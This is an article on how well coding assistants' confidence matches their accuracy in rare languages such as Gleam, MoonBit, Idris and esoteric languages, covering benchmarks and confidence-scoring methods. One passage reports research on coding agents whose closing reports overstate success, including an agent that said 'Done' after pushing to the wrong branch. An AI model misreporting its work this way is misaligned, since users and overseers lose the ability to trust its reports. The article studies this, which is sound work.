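# Calibration of coding assistants in rare programming languages and libraries

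## What calibration means for a coding assistant

A coding assistant writes software from a description in ordinary language, using a large language model, which is a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code. An assistant is calibrated when the confidence it signals matches how often its code is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should work. Most of what researchers know about the reliability of such code comes from Python and a few other popular languages. Good results in those languages may not hold in languages and libraries with little public code.

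Li and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation*, tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on programming exercises in Python and Idris. Idris is a functional language with a strict type system and about 2,300 public repositories on GitHub, compared with 24 million for Python. One Idris exercise, "Bob", asks for a function that gives stock replies to different kinds of remarks, such as questions or shouting. GPT-5's first answer looked reasonable, but the compiler rejected it because it used syntax and library functions that Idris doesn't have. On the 50 exercises available in both languages, all of GPT-5's Python solutions compiled and 45 passed every test. In Idris, it solved 22 of 56 exercises. The prompts asked only for code, so the working Python programs and the broken Idris ones were both presented as finished code, with no accompanying remarks.

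### How a model writes code

A language model produces text in tokens, short pieces that may be a word, part of a word or a symbol such as a bracket. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the prompt and the text it has written so far. It picks one, often the most probable, appends it and repeats. In the main stage of training, the model learns which continuations are likely by being adjusted to give high probability to the token that came next in the training text. Later stages can reward working programs directly, but a token probability is still the probability of the next piece of text.

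For this the model needs examples, and their number varies enormously between languages. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) counted 21.5 million public GitHub repositories for Python in July 2025, 22,200 for Racket, 2,900 for Gleam and 400 for MoonBit. They class Gleam and MoonBit as "no-resource" and Racket as "low-resource", but the low-resource class is very wide and also includes R, with 981,000 repositories. Here, a rare language is any language with little public code and so presumably little in the training data. Repository counts are only a stand-in for training data, which outsiders seldom get to see.

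Libraries can be rare in the same way. A library is a package of ready-made code that programs use through an API, which is the set of functions, parameters and types the library offers. A Python program that calls an obscure or company-internal library therefore relies on an API that is unfamiliar to the assistant, even though every line is Python.

The problem is worse for new languages. *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies Cangjie, a language released in 2024 for HarmonyOS apps, and points out that a young language has unfinished documentation and unsettled idioms as well as little code. The model's training data may also be out of date. In *When LLMs Don't Work for Coding* (2025), the developer AkitaOnRails describes Google's Gemini repeatedly producing Zig code that no longer worked, though it wrote a flawless build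 script in bash, a very common shell language.

When a model has few examples of a language to draw on, it still has to produce a next token, and it tends to borrow from better-known languages. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solves 95.7% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, in Python. When Cheng's group translated the problems into Cangjie, GPT-5 solved 6.7% without help. Across the six models they tested, 84% of the unaided failures contained syntax from other languages, such as Python-style loops, which the Cangjie compiler does not accept. In another case, a model with Cangjie documentation in its prompt called "substring", a function that exists in many languages but not in Cangjie.

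Because there is always some doubt about what a model saw of a real language in training, Bannihatti Kumar, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Syntax Without Semantics*, invented a language, PyLang, with familiar brackets and semicolons but no "for" loops and no standard library. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 solved 87.5% of 352 problems in Python and 58% in PyLang, even though the prompt included the full PyLang specification and example snippets. It solved 112 problems only in Python and 8 only in PyLang. When only the Python program worked, the two programs used the same algorithm 77% of the time. Part of the gap comes from PyLang being deliberately sparse, which means everything has to be built by hand. Still, the pattern explains why such failures are hard to spot, because the program's plan is sound and a reader who does not know the language cannot tell that a part is missing.

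### Calibration, discrimination and overconfidence

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, carry it over to programs: if it rains on 70% of the days for which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated. For code the condition reads

P(the code is right | confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every value of *p*.

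A program usually counts as right if it passes a set of tests, but there are other standards, and a confidence score calibrated for one standard can be misleading for another. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026), for example, examines whether confidence matches the chance that code is secure, which is a separate standard because insecure code can pass every functional test.

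Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked working program has a higher score than a randomly picked broken one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Overconfidence is the amount by which mean confidence exceeds the share of answers that are right.

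Suppose an assistant writes 100 programs in a rare language and 40 of them work. Here are three confidence scores it might attach to them:

| Score | Confidence given | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 40% to every program | 40% | none | 0.5 |
| Inflated | 95% to the 40 that work, 85% to the 60 that fail | 89% | 49 points | 1 |
| Graded | 70% to 50 programs, of which 35 work; 10% to the other 50, of which 5 work | 40% | none | 0.81 |

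The flat score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which program to check. Spiess and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 solved about 72% of one set of Python problems, so a rule that always reports 72% would look perfectly calibrated. The inflated score separates good programs from bad ones without error, but anyone who takes "85%" literally will accept 60 broken programs. Inflation is easier to fix than a flat score, because someone who has tested a sample can learn that 85% means "broken" and relabel the scores. Relabelling can't fix the flat score because every program has the same number.

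The most important problem for rare languages is that an assistant can be calibrated on average but overconfident in them. For example, an assistant might write 100 Python programs, of which 90 work, and 100 programs in a rare language, of which 40 work. If it reports 65% confidence in each program, it is calibrated overall, because 130 of the 200 work. But it is 25 points underconfident in Python and 25 points overconfident in the rare language. For this reason, *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) computes overconfidence separately for each language, and it reports more overconfidence in the rarer ones.

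### Three meanings of "signals lower confidence"

So far "confidence" has been a number that simply comes with the code. In practice the word covers three signals, which need not agree.

*Token probabilities* are the numbers the model computes while writing. Someone with access to them can average them over a program and use the result as a confidence score. Spiess and colleagues found that Codex, an early OpenAI code model, was well calibrated when predicting the next token but not when completing whole lines. Among thousands of one-line Python completions, those with an average token probability above 90% passed their tests only 52% of the time. The average was severely overconfident, but it was still somewhat informative, since only about 30% of all completions passed. The models in that study are now several generations old, but there is still reason to distrust the average.

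*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) examines models' written reasoning and finds higher certainty on digits and symbols than on words that carry meaning, and higher certainty on the later pieces of a word than on its first piece. Code is full of symbols and long names. If a model invents a function name, any real uncertainty is probably in the first piece or two, and averaging certainty over the whole name and its brackets and commas would understate it.

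*Stated confidence* is the model's answer when someone asks how likely its output is to be right. The model generates this answer token by token, just as it generated the code, and the answer need not match the probabilities behind that code. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 openly available models' ratings of their own answers, on a scale from 0 to 10, with their internal probabilities on eight classification tasks. The average correlation across individual questions was 0.135, close to none. Models that had gone through instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, gave higher ratings and were worse calibrated than their untuned versions. The questions had fixed answer options, so the figure may not carry over to programs. But Spiess and colleagues, who studied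 code, also found no consistent relation between token probabilities and the confidence that models gave when prompted to reflect on their answers.

*Tone* is the wording around the code, such as whether the reply opens with "Here is the function" or "I think this should work". It is the only one of the three that a user gets without asking. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether hedging phrases have a stable meaning for each model. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling further answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted it. Then they averaged these estimates over all sentences with the same hedge. Across 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the averages for different hedges were close together and shifted between kinds of task. Most models ranked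 the phrases in a fairly steady order, but part of that consistency came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. Without the unhedged sentences, the agreement in ranking for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. The prompts also told the models to hedge when uncertain, which a developer's request for code rarely does.

When an assistant works as an agent, editing files and running commands on its own, its tone shows mostly in the closing report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts false claims in such reports and finds that 69% of them overstate success, though this percentage does not measure how common false claims are. In one case, the agent reported "Done" after all 225 tests it ran had passed, but it had pushed its changes to a branch that the requested pull request did not use. The evidence on frequency is mixed. *Quantifying Overclaiming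 Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) finds that agents commonly mislead about incomplete work, whereas in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) most agent set-ups had no case in 12 runs of taking a shortcut and reporting the job as done.

Difficulty may account for some of the difference, since the assays used small repositories and one-line instructions. The overclaiming study suggests, but did not test, that training rewards models for appearing to finish a task. A model that finishes an easy task can truthfully say so, but on a hard task, claiming to have finished is much easier than finishing. If this is right, coding assistants are likely to report confidently on broken code in rare languages, where ordinary tasks become hard.

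A model can thus be uncertain by one signal and certain by the others. In the example of the invented "substring" call, the model might give the first token of that name a probability of 40%, with the rest spread over alternatives. It might still rate its confidence 9 out of 10 when asked, and the sentence above the code might read "This function returns all prefixes of the string." The token probabilities would warn an engineer who had access to them, but a developer usually sees only the finished text and would get no warning.

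### Who needs the answer

A developer working in an unfamiliar language depends on these signals more than anyone, because they are less likely to notice errors by reading the code. Zhang and colleagues note that many deployed systems do not expose internal probabilities. With those systems, the developer has only the tone of the answer and whatever confidence the model states when asked. Discrimination matters most to this developer because, with an hour for checking, they need to know which of ten functions to look up in the documentation.

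A team choosing a tool also needs calibration so that it can set rules for reviewing code. Spiess and colleagues suggest reviewing high-confidence code lightly, reviewing medium-confidence code with care, and rejecting the rest or changing the prompt. These thresholds work only where a given score means the same chance of correct code, so a team that sets them on its Python work may accept broken code in its one Gleam service. The team may also be able to get better code from the assistant. The programmer Simon Willison advises trying another model that may have better training data for the platform, or pasting a few dozen lines of example code for an unknown library into the prompt. In the Cangjie study, a syntax summary of about 2,100 tokens raised GPT-5's average pass rate from 4.8% to 50.4%. A confidence score that was badly inflated before that change could be roughly right or even too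 low afterwards, so the team has to measure calibration on the set-up it will use.

Before testing an assistant, an evaluator has to decide which of the three signals to record, what counts as a correct answer, and whether to report calibration and discrimination for each language or only for the whole test. The last choice can reverse the verdict, as it does for the assistant that reports 65% for everything. Reporting each language separately requires enough tasks with known answers in each one, and for a language with 400 public repositories, somebody usually has to write those tasks by hand.

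## Measuring how accuracy falls in rare languages

To find out how far accuracy falls in rare languages, an evaluator has to measure how rare each language is and how often the assistant's programs in it work. Rarity is hard to measure because counts of public code disagree, and a fair comparison of accuracy requires the same tasks in every language.

### Ranking languages by rarity

The easiest way to rank languages by rarity is to count their public repositories on GitHub. Giagnorio and colleagues found 517,000 for Lua, 155,000 for Haskell and 81,000 for Julia, which places all three between Python and Racket. But a model can only learn from code that existed when its developer collected the training data. Only 560 of Gleam's 2,900 repositories and 7 of MoonBit's 400 existed before March 2024, the latest known cutoff among the models in that study. The order can also change depending on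 which repositories are counted. R has nearly twice as many as Lua, but slightly fewer with at least ten stars (18,000 against 19,000), a rough sign that other people found them useful.

Repository counts made with different methods can't be compared directly. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, counted only repositories whose owners had tagged them with the language's name. They found 684,596 for Python, about a thirtieth of the figure above, and 2,028 for Brainfuck, a language with eight one-character commands. Sharma and Chopra argue that tags undercount every language alike, so the ratios still hold. This is doubtful, because a repository tagged "brainfuck" may well contain a Brainfuck interpreter written in another language, and few people tag an ordinary Python project "python". An earlier abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* reported that its languages had 1,000 to 100,000 times less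 training data than Python, whereas the current version reports 340 to over 60,000 times fewer repositories. These estimates are good enough to distinguish Python from Julia, but too imprecise to distinguish Julia from Racket with any confidence.

Public training sets are closer to what models are trained on. The largest for code, The Stack v2, covers 619 languages, but ten of them make up over 90% of it. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the shares: 17.04% for JavaScript, 8.38% for Java, 3.56% for Python, 0.35% for R, 0.10% for Julia and 0.07% for Fortran. Models usually do at least as well in Python as in JavaScript, even though Python's share is about a fifth as large, so volume is a poor guide to accuracy among the popular languages. Duplicate files are one reason. After removing them, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language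 for Tokenmaxxing*, put Java and Python at around 200 GB each, Rust at 12 GB and OCaml lower still. They assume that AI companies' private training data has a similar mix.

Popularity indices such as TIOBE and RedMonk reflect the training data less directly, since they track things like search results and online discussion. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny et al., 2026) used both, along with GitHub and Stack Overflow rankings, to choose twelve languages to test. That use is sensible, but the indices can mislead as a measure of rarity, because a language like COBOL can be used in much of the world's banking software while most of its code stays private.

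These proxies don't account for what developers do after the first stage of training. Boruch-Gruszecki's group had Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, write programs in a rare language, then ran the programs and rewarded the ones that produced the right output. The model could start learning from an accuracy as low as 0.09%. After this training, it rivalled open models with 16 to 70 billion parameters in Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran. The method needs problems and a working compiler or interpreter, but no example programs in the language. A company can therefore use it to make a model good at Fortran even though Fortran remains rare on GitHub.

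### Giving every language the same test

The usual score is pass@1, the pass rate on a single attempt. It is comparable between languages only if the tasks are the same. *LoLBench* (2026), for example, gives agents long development tasks in large software projects, with different projects for each language. Averaged over 28 agents, the pass rate on the tests for the new functionality was 46.3% in Rust, 31.7% in Python and 6.0% in Java. Java has far more public code than Rust, so the Java tasks were presumably harder. McEval's tasks also differ between languages. It covers 40 languages, but with only about 50 tasks in each, fewer than ten of them hard.

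MultiPL-E, which Cassano and colleagues published in 2023, translates Python coding problems into other languages, at first 18 and now 24. The problems come from HumanEval and from MBPP, a set of short beginner exercises. MultiPL-E converts each problem's function signature, description and tests, and the model then writes the function body.

Translation distorts the tasks in several ways. Some problems make sense only in Python, so Giagnorio's group had to drop 6 of 161 HumanEval problems and 27 of 399 MBPP problems when extending the two sets to Gleam and MoonBit. Terms also change meaning, since what Python calls a list is an "Array" in MoonBit. Tests are especially difficult in rare languages because few people can check them. The group had ChatGPT draft the tests but had to make major repairs because ChatGPT wasn't proficient in the languages either.

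These distortions can raise or lower scores. Mechanically converting Python types may make a task harder by requiring a function that no experienced programmer in the target language would write. But the prompt also supplies the function's signature, which can make the task easier because the signature may be the hardest line to get right in a rare language. For example, one MBPP problem asks for the volume of a cube, and in MoonBit the model only has to add "return l * l * l;", which is also correct Java. Giagnorio's group thinks such problems explain why models that barely know MoonBit still solve up to 18% of MBPP in it.

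Ivanova's and Boruch-Gruszecki's groups avoid translating tests by asking for a complete program that reads and prints text, so the same test works in any language. For example, a program that detects non-prime numbers should print "True" when given "10". This approach can also bias scores. R has three interfaces for input and output but only one portable way to read the test's input, which Boruch-Gruszecki's group had to explain in the prompt. Without that explanation, a model might score low in R only because its programs can't read the input.

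The measured gap between popular and rare languages can also be distorted by leakage, which occurs when solutions to the test problems appear in a model's training data. People post solutions mostly in popular languages, so leakage should raise those scores most and make the gap look bigger than it is. LiveCodeBench, a Python benchmark, continually adds new contest problems and records their release dates, so evaluators can use only problems newer than the model. Multi-LCB extends the same problems to eleven more languages, and Ivanova and colleagues found signs of leakage that varied by language.

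A benchmark can make the gap look too small if it is so easy that a model solves nearly all the tasks in Python and most of them in a rare language. o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, solved 97% of HumanEval in Python and 80% in Racket, a gap of 17 points. Giagnorio's group then collected the hard problems from all 40 of McEval's languages, removed duplicates and problems without tests, and translated the remaining 227 into each of their nine languages. On this set, McEval-Hard, o3-mini solved 89% in Python and 52% in Racket, a gap of 37 points.

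### Pass rates in languages people use

The McEval-Hard results are useful because the problems are the same in every language, while the amount of public code varies by almost five orders of magnitude between languages. Each figure is a single-attempt pass rate averaged over ten runs.

| Language | Public repositories | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 78% | 89% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59% | 86% |
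| R | 981,000 | 55% | 80% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65% | 69% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 54% | 84% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 52% | 73% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32% | 52% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 1% | 0.2% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 1% | 1% |

Accuracy clearly falls from the top of the table to the bottom, but repository count is a poor predictor of accuracy in the middle. o3-mini did better in Haskell than in R or Lua, even though both have several times as much public code. Across four models and three sets of problems, Lua beat R in 11 of 12 comparisons. Giagnorio's group suggests that Lua benefits from looking more like Python.

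The table also suggests that reasoning before answering helps in moderately rare languages. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first, lost 24 points between Python and Haskell, while o3-mini, which does, lost 5. Reasoning made no difference in Gleam and MoonBit, probably because the models didn't know the grammar. Syntax errors made up about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures in those two languages and up to 90% of o3-mini's in Gleam. In the other languages except Java, they typically made up less than 10%.

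The drop in accuracy also varies by model. In Multi-LCB, Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode solved 74% of recent contest problems in Python and 48% of the same problems in Rust. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, solved about 71% in both languages. Choosing between the two models by Python score would therefore favor Qwen3-235B, even though it scored about 23 points lower in Rust.

Most people don't write contest problems, so results from other kinds of work are useful. In *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026) gave nine models from 2024 and early 2025 the homework from a second-year university course in OCaml. The ten assignments contained 53 tasks, ranging from simple recursion to writing a type checker, and each model received a whole assignment at once. To earn the top grade, "mastery", a solution had to pass every test and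 follow the instructions, for example by not using forbidden library functions. The best models reached mastery on 74% of the problems and GPT-4o on 69.8%, but the average over all nine was below 50%.

The researchers note that models do much better than this on introductory exercises in Python and Java, but they warn against a strict comparison because the OCaml course tasks are longer, more advanced and graded more strictly. The study therefore shows how useful these models were to an OCaml student, but not how much of the shortfall comes from OCaml being rare. The same models were also tested on 150 faulty programs by real students. They did about 5% better at fixing syntax and type errors than at fixing logical errors or writing code from scratch.

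### EsoLang-Bench

EsoLang-Bench, first released in March 2026, tests the extreme case with five "esoteric" languages, which their inventors made as jokes or puzzles rather than for practical work. Besides Brainfuck, they are Befunge-98, in which execution moves around a two-dimensional grid; Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks count; Unlambda, which has functions but no variables; and Shakespeare, in which programs take the form of plays. In principle, each can express any program that Python can.

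Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems, 20 in each of four difficulty tiers. Examples are adding two numbers (easy), shifting each letter of a word by three places (medium), checking whether parentheses balance (hard), and finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list (extra hard). Each problem has six tests, and a program has to pass all six. They tested GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5.

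Each model tried every problem under five prompting strategies, all of which included documentation for the language. The first added nothing else, and the second added three worked examples. In the third, the model saw the interpreter's output and could revise its program up to five times. The fourth added a second model as critic, and the fifth divided the work between a planner, a coder and a critic.

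In Python and JavaScript, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems, and Qwen and Kimi solved 79. The best results in the esoteric languages were far lower:

| Language | Tagged repositories | Best with documentation only | Best under any strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 6.2% | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0% | 1.2% |
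| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The top score of 11.2% represents nine solved problems, all from the easy tier. No model solved a medium, hard or extra-hard problem in any of the five languages. More attempts hardly helped. With eight tries per problem, GPT-5.4's score rose from 5.0% to 8.8% in Befunge-98 and stayed at zero in Whitespace.

Sharma and Chopra report that the three worked examples added 0.8 points on average. Their published scores for each model and language give a smaller average gain of about 0.3 points, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The examples were also problems from the benchmark, such as printing "Hello World". If those problems stayed in the scored set, a model could have gained almost 4 points just by copying. The Whitespace score of zero would then mean that no model reproduced even a program in its prompt.

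With better tools, some agents solved most of the same problems. The EsoLang-Bench website reports that the coding agent Codex, with access to an interpreter, reached 13.8% in Brainfuck. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) later tested six agents on all the languages except Unlambda. Each agent kept its files from one problem to the next, could run code without limit, and had three chances to submit a solution. GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%. Weaker agents gained much less from the same tools: Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 24.7% and Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%.

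The strongest agents often avoided writing the esoteric language directly. To add two numbers, Opus first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed. When the researchers banned such generators, Opus went from solving 64 Brainfuck problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. A large part of the agents' success in Brainfuck therefore came from their skill in Python.

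### Rare or just difficult?

EsoLang-Bench can't show by itself that rarity causes the collapse in accuracy, because its languages are difficult on purpose. A program that takes one line in Python may need thousands of symbols in Brainfuck, and an expert would struggle with it too. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that both rarity and difficulty contribute, but they argue that rarity is the main cause because AI systems can solve olympiad mathematics, so these simple problems can't be too hard for them. Their argument doesn't address the difficulty of writing the solutions in Brainfuck, which may be laborious for anyone, however much Brainfuck they have read.

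The order of the scores doesn't settle the matter either, because Befunge-98 has fewer tagged repositories than Whitespace but the best results of the five languages. One of the authors solved most of the problems using only the documentation in the prompt, so the tasks are possible. But the study made no comparison with ordinary programmers, so it's unknown how hard the tasks are for people.

Gleam and MoonBit provide better evidence because their designers meant them for everyday programming. They have ordinary functions, variables and types, yet the models in the McEval-Hard comparison solved at most about 1% of the problems. Giagnorio's group then trained two open Qwen models further on public code and documentation, using 28 million tokens for Gleam and 14 million for MoonBit. Pass rates on McEval-Hard rose to around 15%, and to more than 25% after a further step restored the models'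 ability to follow instructions. The languages had not changed, so lack of data must have caused a good part of the original failure.

A language's difficulty still matters. Two of the strongest agents of early 2026 solved only about a third of the problems when they had to write Brainfuck directly, without generators, even with unlimited test runs. The results for esoteric languages are therefore too pessimistic for someone who works in Julia or Gleam. Sonnet 4.5 lost about 30 points in the invented language PyLang. Although PyLang has no standard library, that result is probably a better guide to how much unfamiliarity lowers accuracy in a language with normal syntax.

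### The size of the gap in current models

In the most recent comparison on practical languages, accuracy hardly depended on the language. Wu and colleagues gave five models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same 100 contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. The conditions were favourable, because the models worked as agents, could see all the tests, and could run them within a limit of 40 turns and ten minutes per problem. Only Gemma 4, a small open model from Google, showed a clear gap, doing much worse in OCaml.

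Instead, the models needed more attempts in OCaml than in Python, so they produced 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens on the same problem. Qwen3.6, another small open model, typically had a correct Python program after one turn and a correct OCaml program after six. Of Gemma's failed OCaml drafts, 92% didn't compile. In one case, it kept the same algorithm throughout, repeated the same type errors for several turns, and passed every test as soon as it found the faulty piece of OCaml.

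For the strongest models of mid-2026, the accuracy gap in a moderately rare language such as OCaml is close to zero if the assistant can compile its code and run good tests. The gap can still be very large when the assistant has one attempt and no tools. Compared with Python, GPT-5 lost about 50 points in Idris and 89 in Cangjie, and GPT-5.4 lost more than 97 in each of the esoteric languages when it had only the documentation. Newer models may have narrowed these single-attempt gaps. But a developer who pastes a first draft from a chat window into a Gleam project, without tests, is much closer to the single-attempt case than to the one with a compiler and tests.

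## Getting a confidence score from the assistant

A developer with an untested first draft in Gleam needs to estimate how likely it is to work. Some methods for this use the numbers a model computes while writing, so they require an open model or a vendor that reveals those numbers. Others need only the text of the model's answers. Both produce a score, and AUROC measures how well that score ranks working programs above broken ones.

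### Token probabilities

The cheapest scores summarise the probabilities of the tokens in the program, which the model has to compute anyway. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole program, but this product shrinks with length. A program of 600 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, gets a score of 0.002. The geometric mean corrects for length by taking the *L*-th root of the product for a program of *L* tokens:

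geometric mean = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_L)^(1/*L*)

Any mean of the token probabilities can stay high when one token is doubtful, yet one wrong token can break a program. Suppose a program has 60 tokens, of which 59 have a probability of 0.99 and one, in a function name, has 0.30. The geometric mean is about 0.97, compared with 0.99 if all 60 tokens had a probability of 0.99. But if the function doesn't exist, the program fails even if the other 59 tokens are correct. The minimum is 0.30, so it shows that a token is doubtful. Taking the minimum over only the tokens in API names can help check for invented functions.

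*Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared such scores for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three Gemini 2.5 models on problems in Python, Java and SQL. The minimum ranked programs better than the geometric mean in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language. For Gemini 2.5 Pro in Python, the AUROC was 0.76 with the minimum and 0.58 with the geometric mean. The minimum can mislead, however, because a harmless choice, such as a variable name, can also produce a very improbable token. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) therefore proposes averaging the few lowest probabilities.

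Entropy also depends on the probabilities of the tokens the model could have written instead. At each position it is −Σ *p* ln *p*, summed over all possible next tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. If the function-name token at 0.30 had seven alternatives at 0.10 each, the entropy would be 1.97. If it had two alternatives at 0.30 each and one at 0.10, the entropy would be 1.31, although the probability of the written token is the same.

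*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) averages the five highest token entropies in a program. Over five open models and four sets of Python problems, this gave an average AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.56 for the mean entropy of all tokens. In Qwen3-14B, entropy measured on comments alone had an AUROC of 0.375, which means the model tended to be more uncertain in the comments of programs that worked than in those of programs that failed. Even so, leaving the comments out lowered the AUROC slightly, from 0.728 to 0.716.

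In a rare language, token probabilities could fail as a confidence score in two opposite ways. *CodeChemist* (2025), a method for generating code in such languages, assumes that models tend to produce "flat" distributions, with the probability spread over many tokens. Nearly every program would then contain a very improbable token, and the minimum token probability would be low for working and broken programs alike. But a model may also write a whole Python-style loop in which each token follows predictably from the last. The probabilities could then be high throughout a program that doesn't compile. This second failure is more dangerous because the user gets no warning that the code may be wrong.

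### Hidden states

Before a model produces probabilities, it computes hidden states, which are long lists of numbers for each token at each layer of the network. These may contain information about correctness that the probabilities don't. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar et al., 2026) extracts this information from pairs of programs for the same task, one that works and one that fails. The best version of its method for BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that call libraries, averages the hidden states over each program, then subtracts the mean for the failing programs from the mean for the working ones. A new program gets a high score if its hidden state lies far along the resulting direction.

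Scoring takes one pass through the model per program, but it requires access to the model's weights and labelled programs. On BigCodeBench, the direction picked the correct program out of four in 71% to 77% of tasks, depending on the model, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The results were much worse when the labelled programs came from a different set of tasks. With the same settings, a direction fitted on MBPP+, a version of the short MBPP exercises with stronger tests, picked the right BigCodeBench program 36% of the time for Mistral and 41% for CodeLlama and OpenCoder. With a direction fitted on tasks that a language model had written, the figures were 16% to 28%. Transfer from MBPP+ to HumanEval, which also consists of short exercises, worked well with other settings and reached 79% for Qwen. So a direction may carry over between similar tasks, but the loss between two kinds of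 Python task suggests that one fitted on Python may work poorly on Gleam. Fitting it on Gleam requires labelled Gleam programs, which are scarce.

A probe that appears to work may rely on a shortcut. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicts success from the hidden state of the prompt, before the model has written any code. It reports that prompt length alone predicts success better than chance. In a test that mixes languages, the language would be an even stronger shortcut. A probe could get a good overall AUROC by predicting failure for every Gleam program, yet be useless for choosing between two Gleam programs.

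### Agreement among repeated answers

Another approach is to give the model the same prompt several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and see whether the answers agree. This needs no access to the model's internals, but generating ten extra answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating the original. It also needs a good way to decide whether two programs do the same thing. Two correct sorting functions can look completely different, while changing a single ">" to "<" can turn a function that finds the largest number in a list into one that finds the smallest.

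Bouchard and colleagues have a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge whether two programs would give the same output for every valid input. They sort the original answer and ten more into groups of equivalent programs and compute the entropy of the group sizes. The confidence is 1 minus the entropy divided by its maximum, ln 11. If 8 of the 11 programs fall into one group and 3 into another, the entropy is 0.59 and the confidence is 0.76. If all 11 fall into one group, the confidence is 1.

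This score, functional entropy, had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 in Python. In SQL, the AUROC was 0.84 for GPT-4o-mini even though the model solved only 21% of the problems, which is encouraging for rare languages, where low accuracy is normal. But the judge also has to be competent in the language. Bouchard and colleagues estimate that it wrongly treated equivalent programs as different for 10% to 18% of answers in Python and up to 45% in SQL. It could easily do worse in a language that was rare in its training data.

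Running the programs avoids this problem. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue et al., 2026) samples up to 100 programs and runs each on 20 inputs. About half of the inputs are boundary values such as zero or an empty list, and a language model writes the rest. The method doesn't need the correct outputs because it only compares the programs with each other. The agreement between two programs is the share of inputs on which they return the same value or stop with the same type of error.

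These shares form a table with a row and a column for each program. Code-MUE divides the table by the number of programs, *N*, computes −Σ *λ* ln *λ* over the eigenvalues *λ* of the resulting table, and divides that sum by ln *N*. The result is 0 if all programs behave alike and 1 if no two agree on any input. For 11 programs in groups of 8 and 3, with full agreement within each group and none between them, it is 0.24, exactly 1 minus the confidence in the example above. The two methods differ when programs agree on some inputs but not on others, because Code-MUE counts this as partial agreement.

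Ren and colleagues tested eight models on four sets of tasks. Code-MUE had the best AUROC in 26 of the 32 combinations of model and task set, ahead of scores based on comparing text and length or on averaging token probabilities. Its AUROC on MBPP ranged from 0.79 to 0.90. However, they counted a task as solved if at least one of the model's 100 programs passed. The AUROC therefore measures how well the score predicts whether the model can ever solve a task, not whether the particular program a developer receives works.

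Agreement among samples is misleading when they all share an error. In one Python case from the study, DeepSeek-Coder was supposed to write a program that returns the even digits between two integers, which can only be 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. It consistently wrote programs that also return larger even integers, such as 10 and 12. None of the programs passed, yet the uncertainty was 0.05, close to the minimum. Ren's group attributes the error to frequency, since finding even integers in a range is a much more common exercise.

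Habits from a popular language could have the same effect in a rare one. Lists start at position 1 in Lua but at 0 in Python. Suppose a model has to write a Lua function that returns the first item of a list, and all 100 samples contain "return t[0]". For an ordinary list, every program returns "nil", Lua's marker for a missing value, so all 100 give the same wrong answer.

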